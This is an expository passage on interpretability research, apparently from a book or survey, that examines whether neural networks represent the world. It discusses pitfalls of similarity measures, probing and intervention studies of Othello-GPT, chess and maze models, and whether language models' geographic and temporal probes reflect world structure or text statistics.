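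Some measures can give high scores to noise. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the usual form of CKA can reach its maximum on independent random data. This happens because random patterns across very many units are all about equally far apart, so any two tables of their similarities look alike. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, found a related problem when they tested whether activations for mentions of the same person or place cluster together. Random vectors scored almost zero when they had few dimensions but nearly perfectly when they had many. The researchers therefore reduced the activations to 20 dimensions, where the language models still scored well and random vectors did not.

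### Same function, different distances

Two networks can also give the same output for every input and get a low similarity score. Suppose a layer has two units, and the network's output is the sum of their activations. For three inputs P, Q and R, the activations are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3), so the outputs are 0, 2 and 3, and P is closer to Q than to R. In a second network, the first unit's activation is ten times as large and its weight in the sum is a tenth as large. The outputs are still 0, 2 and 3, but Q is now at (20, 0), so P is much closer to R than to Q.

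*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses this problem for networks made only of linear layers. RSA reliably tracks whether two such networks compute the same function only when a further constraint, such as a preference for small weights, leaves a single possible table of similarities. The problem also arises beyond linear networks. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show that networks trained to encode images can have equally good codes with very different similarity tables, and that continued training can make one network's table drift.

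The features a network computes can also distort the comparison. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that two networks that work out whether a sum is odd or even can look less like each other than either looks like a network that computes only simple features. A similarity score, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence about whether two systems work in the same way.

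### Are all models converging on one geometry?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious claim based on similarity patterns. It argues that as neural networks become larger and more capable, their activations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they learn from. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. On this view, pictures and texts are shadows of one world, and good enough models come to represent that world.

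"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measures the similarity of two networks using only each item's nearest neighbours. For each item, it finds the k closest items in each network and calculates the share that the two lists have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than those that did badly. The paper also compared vision models given pictures from Wikipedia with language models given the pictures' captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models.

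The highest agreement was only 0.16, where 1 is perfect. If k is 10, then on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. With 1,000 items, random lists would agree at a rate of about 0.01, so 0.16 is far above chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference between the models.

They support the hypothesis with a mathematical argument about an idealised world of separate events. Certain networks learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. The best solution makes the similarity between the activations for observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to

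K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If each is present 10 per cent of the time and both are present 5 per cent of the time, they occur together five times as often as they would by chance, and K is log 5. Huh and colleagues assume that every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, and that no two events produce the same one. The probabilities are then the same for events, pictures and sentences, so networks trained on pictures and networks trained on sentences should arrive at the same similarities.

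The same assumption prevents the argument from showing what the networks represent. If events, pictures and sentences have identical patterns of co-occurrence, a network that matches one matches all three, just as the layer matched both the towns and their founding dates. Huh and colleagues recognise that the assumption is unrealistic, since a sentence cannot convey everything about watching a solar eclipse and a picture cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They found that language and vision models agreed more when captions were more detailed, as one would expect if lost information partly explains why the models differ.

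Later work has strengthened the evidence that models resemble one another. According to *Representing Beauty* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues showed that one model's activation space can be translated into another's without paired examples, which requires a detailed match between the two. But two copies of a map also match in detail, and that does not tell us which region they show. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) criticizes the hypothesis on this ground, arguing that convergence on similar structures cannot fix content and that an analysis of the tasks is needed as well. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the models are converging to, and that a table of activations reflects the test data as well as the model.

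Comparing models with brains provides another test. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reasons that if models approach an ideal representation of reality and brains share it, then larger and more broadly trained models should match brains better. In vision, however, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that models that were more accurate at classifying photographs matched brain recordings less closely, and RSA gave the same result. Vision models may therefore be converging with one another but not with brains.

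### Judging similarity by distance

None of these studies shows that a system uses the distances that the researchers measure. Shea discusses an experiment by Ian Charest and colleagues in which people may well use such distances. People judged how similar various objects were, and their judgements differed slightly. The distances between each person's own patterns of brain activity predicted how that person's judgements differed from other people's. Shea takes this as evidence that the brain measures the distance between two patterns and bases the judgement on it. If people have also learned from feedback to judge some real similarity correctly, then on Shea's account the distance between the patterns represents how similar the objects are.

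In a comparable experiment on networks, researchers could train several copies, from different random starting points, to estimate the distance between two towns in the valley. They would then test whether the distances among each copy's own activations predict its errors better than the distances among another copy's activations do. If so, the result would reproduce the evidence from people, but it would still be only a correlation.

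Researchers could go further by changing an activation and observing the network's answer. In the layer described earlier, B has an activation of 0.1 and C has 0.3, and the correct answer is 2 km. If the researchers raise only C's activation to 0.7, a network that uses the distance between activations should answer 6 km. But 0.7 is also the normal activation for D, which is 6 km from B. A network that recognises each town separately and looks up the answer in a memorised table would therefore also answer 6 km.

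Raising both activations by 0.4, to 0.5 and 0.7, distinguishes the two explanations. The gap between them is unchanged, so a network that uses the gap should still answer 2 km. A network that relies on a table should now mistake C for D and have no entry for 0.5, so it should answer incorrectly. If the network still answered correctly after such shifts for many pairs of towns, and its answers changed in proportion when the researchers altered the gap, it would meet Shea's requirement of systematic sensitivity to a relation between vehicles.

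The same test could work for a language model that compares colours, although researchers would first have to find the part of its activation space that affects its answers. They would also need pairs of colours for which similarity in appearance doesn't match similarity in word use. Red and green, for example, look very different, but their names often occur together in sentences about traffic lights and Christmas.

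## Do networks trained on game moves represent the board?

Claims about representation are easier to test with board games than with colour words. Researchers can work out the true position after any list of moves, and the rules determine which moves would be legal if one disc were different. Researchers can therefore change what a network's activations indicate about a single square and compare its new predictions with those legal moves.

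### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. In Othello, a player must place each disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in an unbroken row, column or diagonal between it and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. The network has eight layers, each of which passes on 512 activations for every move in the list. It has one token for each of the 60 squares outside the middle four, and nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4.

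Li and colleagues trained one copy of the network on four-fifths of about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The first copy's top prediction was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time and the second's 0.01 per cent, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memorised games cannot explain these results, because when they left out every game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, the network still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent on sequences it had never received.

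They then trained probes to read from each layer whether each square was empty, black or white. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks with one hidden layer. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Small neural network | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

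The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, so the case that the networks represent the board rested on the more powerful probes. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a sceptic could reply that a network with such entangled states doesn't represent the board, even if someone can decode the board from them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the worry that the probe may have computed the board itself. The result from the untrained network is some evidence against this. That network's activations also carry information about the moves, so a probe that could work out the board from any record of the moves should have succeeded there too. But training might only have put the moves into a form that the probe could use more easily.

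Li and colleagues found stronger evidence by intervening on the network. They gave it a partial game, chose one square and adjusted the activations from the middle layers onwards until the probe's output for that square changed. If the edited board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. The network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the edited board, and its predictions after the intervention averaged 0.12.

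A second set of 1,000 tests used boards that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have been switching to predictions it had learned for some other game. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

Li and colleagues used the same technique to find which squares matter to a prediction. They changed the squares one at a time and measured the effect on the probability of the top predicted move. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense because expert moves depend on more than legality.

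### Mine and yours

Linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property, the colour of each disc. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. Linear probes on the network trained on random games reached 99.6 per cent accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", but never exceeded 75 per cent with "black", "white" and "empty".

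A little algebra shows how this can happen. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. Suppose the activations contain m and t separately, and a linear probe calls the disc black when w₁m + w₂t + b is positive. For the two black cases,

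w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0

and adding these gives b > 0. For the two white cases,

w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

and adding these gives b < 0. No choice of weights can satisfy all four. A small neural network can combine m and t to get the colour, so the more powerful probes had probably been doing part of the work after all, although only the last and easiest part.

The choice of labels also affects what the activations represent. Suppose a black disc stays on D3 while Black and White each take a turn. The activations for D3 indicate "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" when White is. If "mine" meant "black", the activations would be wrong whenever White was to move and owned the disc. They must therefore represent ownership relative to the player to move.

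Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" also suits the network's task better than labelling them by colour. A move is legal when it traps "yours" between the new disc and "mine", whichever player is moving, so one set of rules works for both. With colours, the network would need two versions of each rule or an extra step to account for whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. People describe Othello discs as black and white, and a researcher who used linear probes to test only for those colours would have concluded that the network did not represent the board.

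After finding the right directions in activation space, Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a vector to the activations. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the earlier, more complicated method. They could also erase a disc, which left an average of 0.02 errors.

It is easy to compute which squares are empty, because a square outside the middle is occupied exactly when its token appears in the list. A probe could read this with 98.9 per cent accuracy partway through the first layer. Ownership is harder to compute, and it is the part of the board that best meets the "learned" condition in the 2025 definition of a world model by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg.

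The board representation also doesn't explain every prediction. From about move 30, the network increasingly often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Most of the remaining empty squares may be legal late in a game, so the network could be using shortcuts. But editing the board representation after move 30 still changed the predictions as expected, averaging 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network seems to use both the board representation and shortcuts.

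More recently, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a version in which only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. Many lists of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. The networks used nearly the same directions for both games, and directions found with one game worked almost as well for editing the other's board. A separate mechanism, mostly in the fourth and fifth layers, kept track of which game was being played. When the researchers pushed this mechanism towards one game on a list that was legal in both, the predictions shifted towards the moves that were legal only in that game.

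### Many local rules

A person following an Othello game updates the board after each move with one general procedure, looking along every line from the new disc and flipping any discs it traps. Othello-GPT seems to do much of this updating with many narrow rules instead.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe an example from earlier research, a neuron that stands for the rule "if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as yours". The rule doesn't depend on who owned those discs, so it is only a good guess, and other parts of the network have to correct it when it is wrong. It also applies only to those four squares, so a move on A5 needs another rule.

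To find such rules automatically, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree uses a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move to predict how active the neuron will be. In layer 5, which helps turn the board into predicted moves, the trees accurately predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

They then tested whether the network relies on these neurons. For each playable square they chose two patterns that would make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row, and switched off the neurons for one of them. For the 48 squares furthest from the centre, the move lost more than 99 per cent of its probability in 7.7 per cent of positions where only the switched-off pattern made it legal, and in 0.76 per cent of positions where only the other pattern did. The neurons therefore have some effect specific to one pattern. But the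 move usually kept much of its probability, so Singh and colleagues conclude that they missed other mechanisms.

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* may describe one such mechanism. According to Singh and colleagues, the paper identifies circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones and do not consist of local rules.

If the network had a separate rule for every way of making a move legal, it would need 960 rules. Each rule would match one pattern, made up of an empty square, one or more of the opponent's discs in a line next to it, and one of the player's own discs at the far end. A line of L squares has (L − 1)(L − 2) such patterns, counting both directions, so a row of eight has 42. All the rows, columns and diagonals together have 1,036. Subtracting the 76 that start from the four middle squares, which are never empty, leaves 960, an average of 16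 for each playable square. Layer 5 alone has more than two neurons for each pattern, so the network has plenty of room to store the patterns separately.

This finding is consistent with the network representing the board, since the rules in the early layers produce a state for each square and the rules in later layers use that state. But it weakens the inference that a network which handles every line on the board correctly must have a general representation of a line.

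### Chess and mazes

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) extended the method to chess, using networks that received the written records of 16 million games between people, one character at a time. Linear probes identified the piece, if any, on each square with 99.6 per cent accuracy in the larger network, compared with 74.7 per cent in an untrained one. Earlier attempts to edit the board of an Othello network trained on human games had worked poorly, so this result showed that the method does not require random games.

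Karvonen edited the board by subtracting from the activations the direction for a piece that the network was about to move. The share of moves that were legal on the board without that piece rose from 40.5 to 92.0 per cent. The increase is less impressive than it sounds because the unedited network mostly failed by moving the deleted piece. A network with a separate detector for "my pawn is on C2" could improve a great deal just by no longer moving that pawn.

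The intervention also made the positions of other pawns less distinct. The limited size of the network's activation space could explain this. Each square can be in any of 13 states, which takes 12 independent directions to encode, so 64 squares would need 768, but the space has only 512 dimensions. Some of the directions must therefore overlap, and changing one square will disturb others. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the network represents the position as a connected whole.

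Karvonen also found that a probe could distinguish games between weak players from games between strong ones with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent for a probe on an untrained network. Adding a "high skill" vector to the larger network's activations raised its win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent in games that began with 20 random moves. Skill thus passed the same two kinds of test as the board, although it is a summary statistic and has no parts arranged like the parts of anything. Probes and single-square edits therefore cannot by themselves show that a network has a structural representation.

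In a later chess study, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) conclude that the boards their probes extract have no causal role in most of the 24 networks they tested. They played against the networks and tried to make them choose illegal moves. One strategy was to pick the legal move that would make a probe's reading of the board least accurate. If a network relied on the board that the probe reads, this should have caused many errors. Against a network trained on 10 million random games, the strategy forced an illegal move in 54 per cent of games, while playing at random did so in 67 per cent.

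That conclusion may depend on which layer they probed. They trained their probes on the last layer, but probes of Karvonen's networks recovered the board most accurately at layer 6 of 8 in the smaller network and layer 12 of 16 in the larger one. By the last layer, a network may have finished using the board, and the probes could be detecting a leftover copy. The result is good evidence against relying on a last-layer probe, but weaker evidence that the networks never use a board. Language models not specially trained for chess also seem to represent the board. *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026) reports that probes found a representation of chess in a Qwen model and a less accurate one in a Mistral model.

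Mazes make the question about relations more explicit, because a maze's layout is defined by which cells connect. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) used linear probes to reconstruct an entire maze from the activations for a single token. However, these networks receive the maze as a list of connected cells, so the layout is already in the input. A navigation network in *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* (2023) received only the starting layout, an instruction and a list of actions, but probes could still recover the intermediate layouts.

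*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) found features, or recurring patterns of activation, that each stand for one connection, such as the link between cells (4,4) and (4,5). These features represent relations, but a separate feature for every link is like a list of sentences saying which towns are joined by road, whereas a map shows this through a relation between two marks. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) mentions "adjacency heads" in its summary of earlier maze research. These parts of the network transfer information between tokens in a way that respects the layout of the maze, which makes them a better candidate for a map. If a head passes information between two cells' activations exactly when the cells are connected, then a relation between the activations matches a relation in the maze.

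### Sixty-four detectors or one board?

Othello-GPT clearly meets the weakest of the requirements based on Artiga's definitions, because editing the activations that encode a square changes the predicted moves to fit the edited board. But a set of 64 detectors, each tracking the owner of one square, would pass this test too. Meeting the stronger requirements depends on whether the relations among the network's codes for the squares match the relations among the squares themselves, and whether the network uses those relations among the codes.

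Li and colleagues found early signs of a match. Their probes had a set of weights for each square, and they plotted each set as a point in three dimensions. When they drew lines between neighbouring squares, the points from trained networks formed a recognisable but distorted grid. But the untrained network also gave a jumbled version of the grid, and the plots did not measure how good the match was.

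In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) agree that ordinary probes cannot show how a network arranges the squares as a whole. They trained seven language models on Othello and looked for linear mappings from one model's activations to another's. The match was often close, reaching 93 per cent similarity between GPT-2 and Bart, for example. They take this as strong evidence that the models learned the layout of the board, but agreement between models does not establish that they match the board. Yuan and Søgaard also show positions where the square coded most similarly to the predicted move was right next to it. This is the right kind of evidence, but a few examples cannot show how common the pattern is.

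Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, provide the best measurement so far. An ordinary set of linear probes has 192 separate directions, one for each of three states of 64 squares. They instead trained a probe that has one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state, and must build every reading from these. From the activations it computes a matrix B, and its score for square s being in state c is

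score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

The square vectors had only 52 dimensions, too few for all 64 to be independent. The probe still reached 99 per cent accuracy, with just over half as many parameters as the ordinary probes.

Lee and colleagues then checked which square vectors were most alike. About 60 per cent of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were its actual neighbours on the board, and most of the others were in the same row, column or diagonal. They also measured how much of the variation in similarity between pairs of squares could be explained by how many rows and columns apart they were:

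| What the probe was trained on | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's activations | 54% |
| Real game positions, encoded with random vectors | 24% |
| Boards with randomly coloured squares | 3% |

The second row matters because neighbouring squares in real games tend to have related states, which alone produces some of the pattern. Othello-GPT's activations show considerably more of the pattern than that. So relations among the square codes mirror adjacency and lines on the board to some extent, and the match is unlikely to be an artefact of the probe.

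A result from Chawla and colleagues is weaker evidence on this point. They trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a copy of the game with the square names scrambled. After a rotation, the directions for the two games matched with a similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. This shows that the board code doesn't depend on what the moves are called. But sixty-four unrelated detectors could produce the same result, because if each square's code were at right angles to all the others, a rotation could line up the two sets perfectly however we paired the squares.

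Whether Othello-GPT uses the likeness between neighbouring codes is a different matter, and Lee and colleagues say that they have not studied it. There is reason to doubt that it does. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum w · h of the activations h. Suppose we multiplied the activations by an invertible matrix A, chosen so that neighbouring squares' codes were no more alike than distant ones, and replaced w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw. Then

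(A⁻¹)ᵀw · Ah = w · h

and every neuron would compute what it did before. (Othello-GPT also rescales its activations between layers, so that step would need adjusting too.) The network would predict the same moves without the likeness. The thermostat with the scrambled strip worked just as well for the same reason. The likeness may be a by-product of learning about squares whose states tend to go together.

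The network uses some relation between squares, since its neurons respond to combinations such as "G1 is empty, F2 is yours and E3 is mine". But these three codes are connected only because one neuron reads them all, and Shea excludes relations that exist only because of how later processing responds. A collection of 960 line detectors would be very close to the look-up table in Shea's account.

Someone who thinks the network represents the board can point to the flipping rules instead. When a player moves on A4, the code for that move changes the codes for B4, C4 and D4 in later layers. These connections run between the square codes themselves, follow lines on the board, and are needed for the right predictions. They resemble the links between a rat's place cells. The rat learned each of those links separately, but no one takes that as a reason to deny that it has a map. The network also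 usually predicts the right moves when researchers give it a board that could never arise in a game. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) similarly argues that Othello-GPT has learned a hidden model of the game's rules and board from sequences of moves alone.

The comparison with place cells is the best argument for a structural representation here, but it fails in an important respect. Activity spreads from one place cell to the next in the same way whichever cells they are, while no one has found anything in Othello-GPT that treats all lines alike. The impossible boards don't settle whether the network does this, because a board that no game can reach may still consist of ordinary lines, and separate rules for those lines would give the right moves.

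The network also depends less on its representation of the board than Cummins's car depends on its card. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped a disc's colour in the activations at one layer, and it reverted at the next. Later layers can still use the unedited activations for earlier moves, so the network can partly recompute the board.

On present evidence, Othello-GPT tracks the state of every square and uses this to choose moves, which is far more than a counter does. It has a static world model by the 2025 definition. It has not been shown to have a structural representation in Shea's sense, because it is not known to use the relations that best match the board, and the relations it does use may be a long list of special cases.

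Researchers could test this by choosing a long pattern, such as a move on A1 that traps the four discs from B2 to E5 against one on F6, and removing every game in which it arises from the training data. This would have to include games where the move was available but nobody played it, since those would teach the network that the move is illegal. Leaving out the C5 openings did not test this, because the remaining games still contained the same lines. If the network had learned what it means for squares to be in line, it should predict the move on A1 the first time the pattern appears. If it had learned each line separately, it should get that move wrong while still representing the owner of every disc correctly.

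## Do language models represent space and time, or patterns in text?

Researchers who find a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT know what it is useful for, because the rules of the game determine which moves are legal in each position. Representations of place names in a language model are harder to interpret. A model's internal map might represent where cities are, or it might reflect the similar ways people write about neighbouring cities. A probe for latitude would succeed in either case.

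### Reading coordinates from names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) took the idea of a world model literally and tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They ran the names of places, people and works through the models and recorded the activations for the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes on these activations to predict the location of each place and the date associated with each person or work.

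The table gives results for the largest model, tested on names outside the probe's training data. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Names | Number | What the probe predicts | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.864 |
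| Places in New York City | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.746 |

Small neural networks did little or no better as probes. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and it was higher for larger language models.

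Gurnee and Tegmark saw that these scores could mislead, because a model might have a separate feature for each country and no information about where the countries are. Suppose three units stand for Egypt, France and Norway, and exactly one is active for any place name, giving the patterns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A probe with the weights 27, 47 and 65 would put every name at roughly the right latitude. But any two of these patterns are √2 apart, so Egypt's is as close to Norway's as to France's. The relations among the patterns don't match any geographic relations, and the probe's geographic information comes entirely from the labels it was trained on.

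If a model worked like this, a probe trained without any Norwegian places would have learned nothing about the third unit, and would put all of Norway at some default latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by holding out each country in turn. They measured a town's error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the town's true position than its own predicted position was, which would be 0.5 by chance. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the town's country was missing from the probe's training data. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right place. When Gurnee and Tegmark held out centuries of historical figures, the error rose only from 0.115 to 0.119.

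The activations for neighbouring countries seem to resemble each other. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features, because features for regions that cross borders, such as Scandinavia, could produce the same result.

### What word counts already contain

Text contains a lot of information about geography. In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities using only statistics about which words occur together. In 2012 Louwerse and Nick Benesh reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of the fictional Middle-earth. Gurnee and Tegmark cite this research but object that it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations, though they did not try word statistics on their own data.

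In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) trained the same kind of probe on static word vectors, averaging the vectors for the words in each name. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which words a given word tends to occur with. The average can't distinguish two places called London, so Barenholtz also used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. The table compares these with the smallest Llama-2 model on the places and people that have an article vector.

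| Source | R², latitude | R², longitude | Typical error (km) | Correlation with latitude within countries | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

Llama-2 is much more precise about places, but R² is a poor measure of that precision. Barenholtz calculated that guessing the average position for each place's country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. That is higher than the score of any model Gurnee and Tegmark tested, so a score of 0.91 is compatible with knowing only the country.

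Barenholtz also looked for the words whose vectors are most similar to those of place names in a given direction. The vectors of place names further south are closer to that of "dengue". Those further east are closer to the vectors of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those further west are closer to the vectors of American universities such as Purdue. A probe could therefore estimate longitude partly from how similar a place name's vector is to those of British spellings.

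When Barenholtz held out a whole continent, every source, including Llama-2, gave predictions worse than guessing the average. Gurnee and Tegmark may have got better results because a missing country still has neighbours in the training data, while a missing continent mostly doesn't. If so, the activations for nearby places resemble each other without forming one coordinate system that covers the globe.

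However, another of Barenholtz's results favours the language model. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear function could predict from a place's country, and trained a new probe on the rest. Its predictions correlated with latitude within countries at 0.55, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary probe on the same places. When Barenholtz also removed everything the static word vectors could predict, the correlation fell only to 0.46. Llama-2's activations therefore contain more geographic detail than the ordinary probe showed, and averaged word vectors account for only a little of it. Knowing which country each place is in can't explain this detail, but it could still come from text, since writers mention neighbouring towns together.

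The comparison with Wikipedia vectors also gives word statistics an advantage. Those vectors are already matched to the right place or person, which a language model has to identify from the name, and Gurnee and Tegmark built their list of places from Wikipedia articles.

### Why text puts the months in a circle

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically how word statistics can produce maps and calendars. They start by observing that how often two months occur near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year.

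A small example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose we score each pair of seasons by how much more often the two words occur together than chance would predict:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Winter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Methods for making word vectors look, in effect, for vectors whose dot products reproduce such a table. (To get a dot product, multiply the matching coordinates and add the results.) These vectors do so, apart from rounding:

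| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1.22 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| Summer | 0 | 1.22 | −0.5 | 1.12 |
| Autumn | −1.22 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| Winter | 0 | −1.22 | −0.5 | 1.12 |

For spring and summer, for instance, the dot product is 0 + 0 − 0.25 + 1.25 = 1. The first two coordinates put the seasons at equal intervals around a circle, in calendar order. Nothing in the method refers to a cycle. The circle appears because the scores depend only on the interval between two seasons.

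Karkada and colleagues prove the general result. If n words are evenly spaced around a cycle and their scores depend only on the interval, the vector for word i is made up of pairs of coordinates

aₖ cos(2πki/n), aₖ sin(2πki/n)

for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the cases they examined, aₖ gets smaller as k grows, so the plain circle (k = 1) stands out and the rest adds ripples. Years don't wrap around, so they lie on an open, rippled curve. For American states, the largest coordinates change slowly across the country, and a linear probe can combine them to estimate latitude and longitude. The predicted shapes closely matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models.

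When Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from the statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which is also a verb.) Many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and co-occurrences like these contain enough information to recover the order of the months.

This is how a match with the world can be a by-product of a match with text. Let V be a relation among activations, T a relation among words in text and H a relation among things in the world. If

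V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ T(wᵢ, wⱼ) and T(wᵢ, wⱼ) ↔ H(hᵢ, hⱼ)

then V matches H as well, and a network that has learned only T gets the match with H for free. This is the side effect that Williams warned about in the case of colour words. To choose between the two matches, we have to ask which of them explains the network's success.

### Pushing cities off the map

Explaining success requires interventions, and Gurnee and Tegmark ran some preliminary ones. They found single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's. When they held one "time neuron" at different values while the model completed a sentence about when a famous song, film or book was written, the predicted decade changed. Switching off one "space neuron" most worsened predictions of climate codes, mainly for tropical places, and switching off another most worsened predictions of "Europe" after phrases such as "one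 of the oldest cities in". The model evidently uses these neurons. But a neuron for tropical climates or for Europe could be a detector, and none of these experiments changed a represented relation between two places.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) intervened on coordinates directly. They gave GPT-Neo, a small language model, the name of a city followed by "is located in the country of". They took the activation for the last token of the city's name at layer 12 and changed it in 80 small steps, so that the coordinates a probe decoded from it moved either towards the city's true coordinates or away from them. They then let the model finish the sentence.

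| Direction of the push | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Change in how often the right country was in the top five (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the true coordinates | +0.18 | +0.35 |
| Away from the true coordinates | −50 | −70 |

The improvements were tiny but statistically reliable over 100 repetitions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so better coordinates could improve it only slightly.

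The large losses are harder to interpret. Eighty steps away from the right answer can move an activation far from anything the model normally produces, and the model might then fail for reasons unrelated to geography. Random changes would be a useful control. Chen and colleagues found that random noise had no effect, but only in a separate experiment, where a classifier they had trained named the country from the model's last layer. In the same experiment, pushing Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered them for Japan, China and South Korea, though not by enough to change its answer. This result is more informative because the errors moved in a predictable direction. But a model with only a list of countries would respond in the same way, since the probe's directions would then be made of country features.

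Williams has two further objections. First, GPT-Neo learned only to predict text, so researchers should measure its success by the probability of its continuations, not by their truth. Second, Chen and colleagues varied only the match with the world and did not check whether varying a match with text would have had a larger effect.

### Setting the world against the text

Williams proposes a test that varies both how closely a model's activations match the world and how closely they match patterns in text. It needs a domain where the two structures differ, such as capital cities. People probably mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja. Researchers would choose a layer and adjust its activations in two ways. One adjustment would bring the relations between the activations for countries and cities closer to the facts about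 capitals. The other would bring them closer to the statistics about which names occur together. The researchers would then compare how much each adjustment improved the model's performance.

The adjustment towards the facts should improve a text predictor's predictions more than the adjustment towards the statistics if the model retrieves the true capital as a step in predicting the next word, and less if it maps one set of words directly to another. For a chatbot trained on human feedback, Williams would measure success by the number of true answers instead of by improved predictions.

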